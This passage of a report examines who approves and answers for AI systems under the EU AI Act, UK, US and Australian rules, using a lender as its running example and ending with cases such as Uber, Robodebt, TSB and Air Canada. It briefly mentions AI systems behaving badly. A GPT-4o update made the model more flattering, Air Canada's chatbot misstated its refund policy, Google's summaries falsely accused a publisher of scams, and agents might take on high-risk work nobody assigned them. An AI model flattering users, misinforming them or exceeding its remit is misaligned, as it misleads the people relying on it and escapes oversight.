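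Even where the guidance applies, it is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring it. Regulators can still act if poor model management breaks the law or makes the bank unsafe. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, so a small lender might never have had to read it.

The section on bought models is still useful to the lender. It recommends that banks learn how the vendor designed the model and what data it used, check its results over time, and document and justify their own adjustments. So buying a model doesn't move the A for evaluation in the lender's matrix to the supplier.

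### Provider and deployer in EU law

The EU AI Act first divides responsibility between two kinds of company, providers and deployers. According to the website of the Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. The lender in the running example is both, because it built a loan system from a bought model and uses that system itself.

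Assessing individuals' creditworthiness counts as high-risk under the Act. The table matches the lender's tasks with the main duties in *Article 17* and *Article 26*, two European Commission pages that reproduce the law.

| Task | Provider of a high-risk system | Deployer of a high-risk system |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Manage the data used to develop the system | Ensure that input data is relevant and representative, as far as it controls them |
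| Evaluation | Test before, during and after development | No separate testing duty in Article 26 |
| Configuration | Have a procedure for managing modifications | Follow the provider's instructions for use |
| Deployment | Choose and document the route to compliance | Assign competent people to oversee the system |
| Monitoring | Run a monitoring system after launch | Watch the system and report risks |
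| Incident response | Have a procedure for reporting serious incidents | Tell the provider first, then the authorities; stop using a system that presents a risk |

In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties for many high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. They will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

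### When a deployer becomes a provider

Suppose the lender had instead bought a finished loan system and only used it. The supplier would be the provider and would have most of the duties. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, the lender would still become the provider in three situations:

1. It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
2. It substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
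3. It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

The third situation can arise without any change to the model. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, describes a company that licenses a general-purpose chat system and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool sends the system CVs with a prepared prompt and gets back a ranked shortlist. Because recruitment is a high-risk use, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system. According to DLA Piper (2026), the user of a general-purpose tool defines its intended purpose in the legal sense.

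The boundary is less clear if the company gives the chat system to all its staff and some recruiters use it to summarise and compare CVs. Schnurr warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary users into providers. Agents make the boundary even harder to draw, because an agent with access to a company's systems might start doing high-risk work that nobody deployed it for.

The second situation depends on what counts as substantial. In another of Schnurr's examples, a retailer buys a system to rank job applicants, and its HR department uses the vendor's settings to change the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. The code and training data stay the same, but the risk to applicants may change. The lender's new line in the prompt was a change of this kind. Such a change could make the deployer the provider, depending partly on whether the original provider had foreseen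 it in its conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system must pass before launch. A provider that covers more changes in its assessment does more of the work itself and leaves fewer changes for its customers to assess.

If the lender becomes the provider, the supplier stops being the provider of that system but must help the lender. Its duties include sharing technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and giving the lender access for testing. None of this applies if the supplier clearly stated that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. A supplier could put that statement in its terms, and a lender that ignored it would have no legal right to this help, so the lender should read the terms before it builds anything.

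The lender trained a general-purpose model further on its own loan files, which could in principle make it the provider of a new model. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold at roughly a third of the computing power used to train the original, far more than a lender would need. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a company above the threshold is responsible only for its own modification, for example by adding its new data sources to the documentation. For smaller changes, Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) finds that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who must make sure that the modified model complies. There may therefore be nobody who has to update the model's documentation.

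This gap matters less for the lender, which must document its high-risk system anyway, than for a company that trains a model further for a use that is not high-risk.

### The duty to keep an accountability framework

The Act also requires something like a responsibility matrix within the provider. Article 17 lists twelve areas that a provider's quality management system must cover, from testing to record-keeping, and requires an "accountability framework" that sets out the responsibilities of managers and staff in all of them. The article does not require RACI or one accountable role for each task.

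AESIA's guide includes an example table with one row for each of the twelve areas. Five of the rows name two roles. For example, technical standards go to "legal profile + technical profile", and data management goes to the chief data officer "or AI System Owner". The "or" is sensible in a template for companies of different sizes, but each company has to choose one role before it uses the table. The guide also contradicts itself on risk management, which the table assigns to the chief data officer or the system owner, while the explanation a few pages later suggests the chief risk officer. A company that copied both would assign risk management twice.

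If EU financial law already regulates the internal governance of a provider, such as a bank, complying with that law generally fulfils the provider's duty to have a quality management system, including an accountability framework. Only risk management, monitoring after launch and incident reporting remain separate duties. If the lender is such a provider, its inspectors will look for the division of responsibility in its ordinary governance documents.

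### Named managers in the UK

The UK's Senior Managers Regime for financial firms goes furthest, because it assigns responsibilities to named people and makes them personally answerable.

Every senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what that person is in charge of. Some firms must also draw up a responsibilities map for the whole firm. Among firms that only the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates, this applies to those in the "enhanced" tier, according to FD Capital's *Statement of Responsibilities & Management Responsibilities Map*, so a smaller lender might not need one. The FCA's *SYSC 25* (2019) requires the map to list the senior managers' names and the details of their responsibilities, and to show clearly how people share or divide them. The regime therefore permits shared responsibility, which RACI would forbid, but requires the firm to disclose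 it.

The third part is a personal duty. If misconduct occurs in a manager's area, the FCA can fine or ban the manager, but it must prove that he or she failed to take reasonable steps. Doyle Clayton's *How senior management in regulated finance can comply with dual regulation* describes the standard as what a reasonable senior manager with the same role, responsibilities and knowledge would have done. Regulators have used their powers against individuals, including a former TSB executive after a failed IT project.

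The regime has no specific rules about prompts or models. The lender's four approvers would probably not be senior managers, so the map would name the executive above them. An investigator would use the audit trail to trace the refusal to the configuration approver, and the map to trace that approver to the executive. The matrix could then become evidence. If the executive had seen an empty cell in the evaluation row and done nothing, it would be hard to argue that they had taken reasonable steps.

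What counts as reasonable for AI remains uncertain. Linklaters' *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance* reports that Parliament's Treasury Committee asked the FCA in January 2026 for practical guidance by the end of the year. The FCA had told the committee that firms must establish clear lines of accountability for harmful AI outcomes, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*. A later review for the FCA left the regime unchanged, and A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* expected a publication on good and poor practice later in 2026.

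The FCA also uses this format for itself. Its *Senior Managers Regime* (2024) has one chapter on how the regulator allocates responsibilities and another with details of the individuals.

### Who signs off a frontier model?

The company that developed the base model has its own approvers. The largest developers describe part of their approval process in their safety frameworks. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then makes the final decision, which the board can reverse. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide together. They share the decision with the board and with the trust that elects some of the directors before going ahead. Both companies revise these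 documents often, so a lender should check which version was in force when the base model it uses was released.

Anthropic's arrangement is a double assignment under the RACI rule. It is less of a problem than the lender's because, if both parties must approve a release, a disagreement only delays it, whereas a disagreement at the lender about stopping the system leaves it running.

These sign-offs are also narrow in scope, because the frameworks deal with severe dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The update that made GPT-4o more flattering was outside the categories that OpenAI's framework tracked, so even a correct sign-off would not have addressed the testers' doubts. Such a sign-off would be even less useful to a lender who needs to know how the model treats irregular incomes.

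The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers responsibility for more than the final decision. Its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most capable models, distinguishes four responsibilities: overseeing how the company handles severe risks, managing those risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and independently checking that it is adequate. The code suggests, as one way to comply, that the executive in charge of monitoring should not also run research or product development. For the same reason, the lender's deployment approver should not judge the tests for her own launch. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the Act's duties for general-purpose models, including with fines.

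### Where a matrix fails

A matrix normally names roles, and a role can be vacant. If the configuration approver leaves in April and nobody replaces her, her column still shows an A in May. Someone else will probably approve prompt 12, perhaps an engineer who has her password. Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to actual people with the necessary competence, training and authority. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* observes that teams tend to point to an organisational chart instead and assume this is enough.

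Naming people solves this problem, but names go out of date faster than roles. The FCA's rules deal with this by requiring updates. When a firm adds, removes or reallocates a prescribed responsibility, the FCA may consider this a significant change that calls for a revised statement. The lender could similarly keep its matrix current by linking it to the personnel system, so that a resignation immediately flags every row that needs a new person.

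The supplier's column has a different weakness, because the supplier never agreed to the lender's table. The lender can write an R under monitoring to show that the supplier will report changes to the base model, but it also needs a contract that specifies what counts as a change, how much notice the supplier gives and whom it tells. IMDA recommends settling such obligations in the contract and reconsidering the whole deployment if gaps remain. Under the AI Act, a provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model will have to agree in writing on information, technical access and other help. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

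Contracts with individual suppliers still don't cover how the suppliers' products affect each other. Schnurr describes a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. The first rates each patient's risk before surgery, and the third uses that rating to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first vendor then releases a planned and declared update that improves its ratings for elderly patients. The alarms may become less reliable, although nobody changed the alarm system and each vendor did its own job properly. The hospital needs an additional row for testing the systems together, with an accountable person on its own staff, since no vendor sees the whole chain.

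An agent can do the work in a row of the matrix, so the lender can give it an R, but it cannot answer for the result. IMDA recommends tying each agent's identity to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. Only a human user is directly identifiable as a person, so if the agent is tied to another agent or a department, the matrix should also list who is accountable for that supervising agent or department.

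### From a row to a required approver

A matrix is only a process gate as long as it sits in a handbook. To make it a technical gate, the lender has to translate each A into a signature that the software demands. For the evaluation row and the release of 1 July, the translation might be:

```
Task:          test of model 5be0 with prompt 81fa
Accountable:   model approver
Holder:        employee 2217, key 62d1, until 31 December
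Deputy:        employee 3054, key b90c, during absences only
Must not sign: anyone who wrote the prompt or
               asked an agent to write it
No holder:     refuse the release, alert compliance
```

The lender's policy used to require a passed test but no signature on it. Now a person also has to sign to confirm that the test was good enough. Under the line for a missing holder, a resignation blocks the next release until the lender appoints somebody. As before, no approver should be able to edit this list alone, because they could add a friend as deputy.

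The gate does not count the signature of anyone marked R (responsible) as the approval, and it can automatically message anyone marked I (informed). A C (consulted) is ambiguous, because in a standard matrix the accountable person can listen to an objection and go ahead anyway. If the lender wants the head of compliance to be able to block a rollout, it has to require her signature too. Otherwise the gate can only check that she left a comment.

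When two people are assigned to approve a change, software may require approval from only one of them. On GitHub, the CODEOWNERS file lists which people or teams own which files, and a repository can block a change until an owner has approved it. If the line for the lender's prompts names both the configuration approver and the head of compliance, approval from either is enough, even if the lender meant to require both. To require both, the lender needs a separate rule.

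Monitoring and incident response happen after the system passes the gate, so there is no finished work to sign. The gate can still block the system from starting unless each row has a current holder who has accepted the task. For the supplier's row, it can block a new base model that arrives without the supplier's signed notice of what changed. This works only if the lender runs the model itself. If the supplier hosts it, the lender must rely on the contract's notice period.

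## Which laws require a named person to approve, sign or be recorded?

The lender would be choosing to require those signatures. Some laws require a particular person to approve something, sign for it or appear in a log, but most of them concern a document or a whole system rather than an individual output. The clearest exception is the EU AI Act's rule on recognising people from a distance.

### Two people for every face match

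The Act defines a remote biometric identification system as one that identifies people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database. Suppose a casino in a country that allows this uses such a system to compare visitors' faces with photographs of people it has banned, and the system reports a match. Under *Article 14*, as reproduced on the European Commission's page, the casino may not act on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

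The system must also be able to log who they were. The European Commission's *Article 12* lists the minimum contents of the log for such systems, which for the casino might look like this:

```
Period of use:  14 September, 19:02 to 23:40
Database:       banned visitors, version 31
Input:          image from camera 4 that led to the match
Verified by:    guard 118, shift manager 12
```

The minimum does not include what the two people saw, how long they looked, or which version of the model found the match. An investigator could therefore identify the guard and the manager but might not be able to tell whether either compared the faces.

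According to the Act's preamble, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, an incorrect match can have significant consequences for the person concerned. The preamble allows the two people who verify a match to come from different organisations. One of them may be the person operating the system, so a guard who operates it needs only one other person. Because the law requires separate verification, that person should compare the images herself and not just endorse the guard's conclusion. She could still make the same mistake as the guard if both see the same blurred picture.

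Article 14 lets the provider build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Software therefore does not have to block the casino from acting on an unconfirmed match, and a required step in the casino's procedures could be enough. However, the measures must "ensure" that nobody acts without the two confirmations, so a regulator could reasonably ask for more than an instruction in the manual.

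### Exceptions for police and border control

The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This exception matters because a wrong match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border. Article 12 requires the log to identify the people who verify a match under the two-person rule, but does not specify whether the log must still name a single officer who checks a match when the rule does not apply.

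Police who search recorded footage for a particular suspect or convicted person need a different approval. According to the European Commission's page on Article 26, they must request authorisation, beforehand or within 48 hours, from a court or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and open to judicial review. If the request is refused, they must stop at once and delete the personal data linked to the search. They don't need authorisation to initially identify a potential suspect, provided they rely on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence.

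The judge permits the search but doesn't check the match, so this approval cannot replace a check by a second person. The Act also bars police from making a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the system's output, and requires them to document every use in the police file.

Systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes are outside the Act altogether.

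### When the EU duties start

None of this binds the casino yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act, and Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives 27 July 2026 as the date it entered into force. The amendments changed when the two-person rule and the logging rule start to apply, but not their wording.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, the 2 December 2027 date for credit assessment applies to stand-alone high-risk systems in general, including the casino's face recognition. For high-risk systems built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the duties apply from 2 August 2028. The duties on logs, overseers and signatures described below apply from the same dates.

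### Six months for logs, ten years for documents

All high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically, but only remote biometric systems have a minimum list of what the log must contain, and that list includes people. For other systems, the log has to help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring. It isn't clear that an approval typed into the lender's audit trail counts as such an event. The lender could therefore comply with the logging rule while keeping its approvals somewhere else or recording them poorly.

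Providers and deployers must keep the automatic logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service.

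Suppose the Act already applied and the electrician complained nine months after the lender refused her loan. The lender would still have the test reports for its model, but it might have deleted the log showing which model handled her application, since the Act's minimum retention period for logs is six months. It would find it hard to argue that keeping the log for only six months was appropriate for a loan that runs for years. If EU financial law regulates the lender's internal governance, the lender keeps the logs as part of its records under that law, so that law's retention periods also matter.

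### Overseers, test reports and the declaration

Article 26 requires deployers to assign competent people to oversee a high-risk system and to give them the support they need. Under Article 14, the system must allow these people to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. But Article 26 doesn't require the deployer to record the overseers' names or the overseers to approve each output.

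The provider's documents come closer to naming people. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires the technical documentation to include test logs and "all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons". The requirement also covers tests of changes the provider planned in advance. The annex does not define who is responsible, so the signer could be the engineer who ran the test or the manager who accepted the result.

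The rule also covers only test reports that exist, which would have mattered at the lender. Nobody recorded a test of model M7 with prompt 12, so every existing report could have been signed while the decisive test was missing. To notice this, an inspector would have to compare the reports with the provider's testing procedures and with the changes to the system, which the documentation must also describe.

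Smaller companies may provide the documentation on a simplified form, which the Commission has to design. The July amendments extended this option to "small mid-caps", which are somewhat larger. The form's requirements will partly determine how much a small lender must write about each test and who signs it.

Before putting a high-risk system on the market or into service, the provider must also draw up an EU declaration of conformity, which states that the system complies with the Act. Annex V, as Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, requires the signer's name, function and signature, the place and date, and whom the signer signed for. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy, the declaration must also state that the provider issues it under its sole responsibility.

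The signatory's name therefore gives an investigator someone to ask, but the company is responsible for the declaration. At the lender, the signatory might be the head of compliance, who could have signed months before anyone wrote prompt 12. Her signature would show that she declared the system compliant then, but not that she approved the new line or even knew about it.

Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 99 penalties* puts the maximum fine for breaking most of these duties, including all deployer duties under Article 26, at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The maximum for giving authorities incorrect or misleading information is €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. A company that handed over a backdated test report would risk this smaller fine even if its system worked well.

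### The US rule on signatures in drug and device records

American makers of drugs and medical devices have had a more precise rule since 1997, usually called 21 CFR Part 11. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses it to decide when electronic records and signatures are as trustworthy as paper ones. The rule, *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997), was still in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, in August 2026.

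According to the eCFR's *Signature manifestations*, a signed electronic record must clearly show three things:

1. the signer's printed name;
2. the date and time of the signature;
3. the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship.

These details must also appear whenever someone displays or prints the record, so an inspector with a printout can see who signed and why without querying a database.

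The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) also requires companies to link each signature to its record so that nobody can cut out, copy or otherwise move the signature to falsify a record by ordinary means. A scanned signature pasted under a document would not meet this requirement, but a digital signature does because it doesn't match any other record.

Part 11 is much older than SLSA's attestations, but it asks for similar things. The required meaning does the work of the predicate, and the link does the work of the hash. If the lender copied the format, the approval of prompt 12 might read:

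```
Record:     prompt 12, hash c27d
Signed by:  [configuration approver's full name]
Time:       12 May, 15:20
Meaning:    approval
```

The third item on the FDA's list, the meaning of the signature, would improve the EU's test reports. Annex IV requires a date and a signature but not the signature's meaning, so an investigator may not be able to tell whether the signer ran the test, read the report or judged the results good enough. If "review" were written next to her name, a signer could hardly say later that she had only forwarded the file, although the word wouldn't prove that she had read it.

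Part 11 mostly governs how companies sign records. It would not require the lender to sign anything, or require a drug company to have a person approve every output of an AI system. Other FDA rules determine which records need a signature, so the drug company has to check the rules for the particular record.

### California's rule on medical denials

California's SB 1120, which its sponsor called the Physicians Make Decisions Act, goes further by barring software from deciding whether care is medically necessary. Health plans, disability insurers and their contractors may still use AI to help with the review (Tobey, Birrane and Kopans, 2024, *A Look At Calif.'s New AI Law For Health Insurers*). The law took effect on 1 January 2025 (Open Minds, *California Requires AI-Assisted Medical Necessity Decisions To Be Supervised*).

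The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2024) describes the core of SB 1120 as a requirement that a licensed health professional make an individual determination for each plan member. California already allowed only licensed professionals to make such denials, as the judge in the Cigna case noted. SB 1120 adds requirements that the software base its results on specified information and treat patients fairly and equitably.

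The law's wording addresses part of the problem at Cigna. Open Minds reads it as requiring the professional who supervises the software to have reviewed the patient's medical history and other records. No one could do that in the 1.2 seconds per denial that Cigna's patients allege. But the law does not require software to check that the doctor opened the file, so a regulator would need viewing records like those suggested for the lender's case reviewer to show that the review did not happen.

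The law also makes the decision-maker easier to find. SB 1120 amended a section of the Health and Safety Code, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), that requires a written denial to the patient's doctor to include the responsible professional's name and telephone number. A name alone revealed little about the decision in the Cigna case, but with a telephone number the doctor can at least ask what the reviewer looked at.

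According to the California Legislature's summary of the bill, a wilful violation by a health care service plan is a crime. This is harsher than a fine for missing paperwork, but a prosecutor would have to show that the violation was wilful. That may be harder to show for a plan that hires too few doctors and sets them a high quota than for one that openly lets the software decide.

### The Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons

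The US Defense Department reserves a different kind of approval for senior officials. Its directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers weapons that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. Certain weapons need a senior review in addition to the ordinary one. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* lists the officials who must approve:

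| Official | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Under Secretary for Policy | Yes | Yes |
| Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Yes | Yes |
| Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | Yes | – |
| Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment | – | Yes |

The officials approve a weapon system, not each attack, so their role is more like that of the lender's model and deployment approvers than its case reviewer. Because the directive identifies them by office, an investigator also needs the date to find out who held each post.

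The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Congress has since required notification of these waivers in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* (AGORA). Outsiders have had little insight into the reviews. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) describes months of questions to the department about how it was conducting them.

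The review may also have changed. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year after that. The table lists the officials from the 2023 version, so anyone who needs to know who must approve a weapon now should check for a newer one.

A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the department to ask how it would limit the risks of a rapid rewrite if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or made it harder for commanders and operators to exercise judgement over the use of force. Congress may also set its own rules. A Senate panel has approved some on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but a panel's approval does not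 make them law.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says that, under the same memorandum, departments must ensure that no company or other entity can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system on which US forces depend. The lender would have to negotiate such protection in its contract with the supplier. The military is probably more concerned about losing a system in wartime than about tracing decisions, but requiring approval would help with both.

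### Who has to sign for an ordinary output?

The table compares the main rules. The EU duties will apply from the dates given above.

| Rule | Who approves, signs or oversees | What it covers | Must software enforce it? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, two-person rule | At least two competent people, whom the log identifies | Each remote biometric match before anyone acts on it | No, but the system must be able to log the people | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
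| EU AI Act, human oversight | Competent people; no duty in Article 26 to record their names | The system's operation | No, though the system must let them intervene | Same |
| EU AI Act, test reports | The "responsible persons" | Tests of the system | No | Same |
| EU AI Act, declaration of conformity | A signatory with name and function | The system's compliance | No | Same |
| 21 CFR Part 11 | A signer with a printed name | Signed electronic records under FDA rules | Partly: the signature must stay linked to the record | None of its own; other drug and device law applies |
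| California SB 1120 | A licensed physician or other competent health professional | Decisions on medical necessity | No | Wilful violation by a health plan is a crime |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Three senior officials at each of two stages | A weapon system | No | No fines; it is an internal order |

Only two rules in the table, the EU's two-person rule and California's law, require a human decision on each case. Both apply to narrow areas where a mistake can do obvious harm. None of the rules requires a technical gate, though a company may find one the easiest way to comply.

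If the lender refused the electrician in 2028, it would need a signed declaration for its loan system, signed reports of its tests and competent people to oversee it. It would also have to tell her that it used a high-risk AI system in the decision. But these duties would not require anyone to sign her refusal or the log to name the case reviewer. The lender would need a procedure for managing modifications, but these duties would not require a named person to approve prompt 12. An investigator could find out who approved the configuration only if the lender had chosen to record that person's name.

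Most everyday AI systems have even fewer requirements because they are not high-risk. IAPP contrasts a chatbot that answers employees' general questions with a system that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. Whoever decides whether a system is high-risk therefore also decides whether most of the EU signatures are needed. IAPP recommends an approved note explaining the classification, because a company without one will struggle to defend it. The note should name the person at the lender who classified the system.

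## Who has been held responsible after something went wrong?

Even where no law requires a named approver, someone is usually held responsible once a system has hurt people or cost them money. In well-documented cases since 2018, it has been a test driver, a bank executive, a group of government officials, or a company. The outcome depended partly on the law and partly on whose actions the records showed. Some of these systems were too simple to count as AI, but investigators still had to trace an automated result to the people behind it.

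### The safety driver in Uber's test car

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had designed the software not to brake hard when it could no longer avoid a crash, and had switched off the car's original emergency braking. The company relied on the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to step in. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

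Video from a camera inside the car showed Vasquez looking down towards her phone for an extended period. Streaming records showed her account playing a television show from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., and the crash happened at 9:58. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its drivers and lack of measures against automation complacency.

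The records on Uber's managers were much less detailed than those on the driver, Vasquez, whose last movement an investigator could time to a fiftieth of a second. In September and October 2017, Uber went from two people in each test car to one, which allowed it to run more cars. The decision can be dated only to within those two months, and the NTSB describes it as the company's operational decision without naming who made it. Managers could check the cabin videos for phone use, but Uber could not document how often they did, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had ever checked Vasquez's. Uber knew that phone use was a problem, because it had caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rules in the eleven months to February 2018.

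A county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber in 2019. Prosecutors charged Vasquez, the backup driver, with negligent homicide in 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, which adds that Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, as Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports. The NTSB's chairman had assigned responsibility more widely, calling the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by the organisation, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019).

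### The moral crumple zone

Vasquez may have been what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the person closest to an automated system can take the blame despite having had only limited control, and that this protects the technology and the company behind it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

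The Uber case partly fits this description. Vasquez had a steering wheel and a brake, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. She also broke a rule she knew. But she had no say over the disabled emergency braking or the missing second person. In *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green points out that the car had completed the test route 72 times without trouble, and he considers the loss of vigilance inevitable. He finds it inexplicable that the NTSB recognised this and still named the driver as the probable cause and Uber only as a contributor.

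Green's argument is a strong criticism of the design, but it does not fully excuse Vasquez. Even an alert person's attention drifts after many uneventful trips, just as the testers of Claude Code blocked fewer dangerous commands late in a session. But watching a phone is a choice that makes the drift worse. It is more troubling that only one of the people whose choices contributed to the death was convicted of a crime. Amazon likewise drew attention to the people nearest the tool when it attributed its Kiro outage to "user error," although it blamed no one by name.

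At the lender, the case reviewer is the most exposed to blame. Her name is on the electrician's refusal, and the record shows she spent four seconds on it. If the lender kept equally precise records of who set her quota, an investigator would be less likely to blame only her.

### Robodebt and the officials who had been warned

Senior people received most of the blame for Australia's Robodebt scheme. From 2015, the government used an automated process to look for people it had overpaid in benefits. The process took a person's yearly income from the tax office, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported.

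Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her income for the year was A$13,000, an average of A$500 a fortnight. The system would count A$500 of income in each fortnight for which she had correctly reported none. She would then receive a demand for repayment unless she could prove otherwise, often with payslips from years earlier.

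The Federal Court found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. Anyone with a calculator could reproduce the error that caused these claims, but it was still unclear who had known that the method was unlawful.

A royal commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, answered this in July 2023, mostly from internal documents. Government lawyers had advised in late 2014 that averaging income in this way was inconsistent with the law. A briefing to the responsible minister, Scott Morrison, in early 2015 indicated that the law might need to change, but the proposal later put to cabinet said it did not. The commission found that Morrison had allowed cabinet to be misled because he did not ask the obvious question of why this had changed. It also found that Kathryn Campbell, head of the department that ran the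 scheme, had not corrected the misleading proposal. Morrison rejected the findings against him.

An approval record, such as a signature on the cabinet proposal, would have shown who agreed to the scheme, but the earlier legal advice showed what they had reason to doubt. In 2018 an outside law firm also advised that the averaging was unlawful, but the department left the advice in draft. An approval log that accepts only final documents would have excluded it. The lender should therefore let its approvers attach drafts and objections, and should record when someone withdraws one.

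In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that twelve current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times. Those still employed faced penalties such as fines and demotions, but those who had left could not be penalised. The royal commission had also recommended further action against some people, but it did so in a sealed chapter, so the public could not see all of the names.

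### The fine for TSB's chief information officer

A regulator can hold one executive responsible without proving that he caused the fault, as happened at the British bank TSB. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform over a weekend. Many customers could not reach their money or use online banking properly, and the problems lasted for months. UK regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in December 2022.

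In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' financial soundness, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed its main IT supplier properly. He held a post under the Senior Managers Regime, so the regulator didn't first have to work out whose job it was to oversee the technology.

Before the move, the supplier confirmed to TSB in writing that it was ready. The regulator noted that parts of this confirmation were forward-looking, describing work the supplier still expected to complete. The document might have protected Abarca, but it became evidence against him because it showed that he had accepted less assurance than a careful reader would have.

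The lender's deployment approver could face the same problem. If the base model's supplier writes that it "expects to complete testing" before delivery, a gate that checks only for a signed letter will let the model through, so the approver still has to read the letter.

### A chatbot's promises and a search engine's summaries

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the customer didn't have to identify anyone inside the company. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died in 2022. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. The chatbot linked to another page of the website, which said that customers had to apply before travelling. The airline refused his refund request.

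In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal said the airline was in effect describing its chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and rejected this argument. It found that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, and that a customer had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another.

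Moffatt's own screenshot of the conversation was the decisive record. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used or how the chatbot worked, and nobody needed to know who had approved it. Without the screenshot, Moffatt would have depended on the airline's logs.

Schneier on Security's *AI and Liability* (2026) argues from the case that the law should treat an AI agent as an agent of whoever deploys it, so a company would answer for its AI's summaries as it would for those of human writers. The tribunal's decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a misleading statement rather than an action such as a purchase. But this rule would clearly help customers, who can rarely see what happens inside the company.

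In May 2026, a regional court in Munich reached a similar result, holding Google directly liable for false statements in its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*). A summary had wrongly described a publishing house as running subscription scams. The decision was an interim injunction, and Google planned to appeal (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*).

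### Tesla and the driver who looked down

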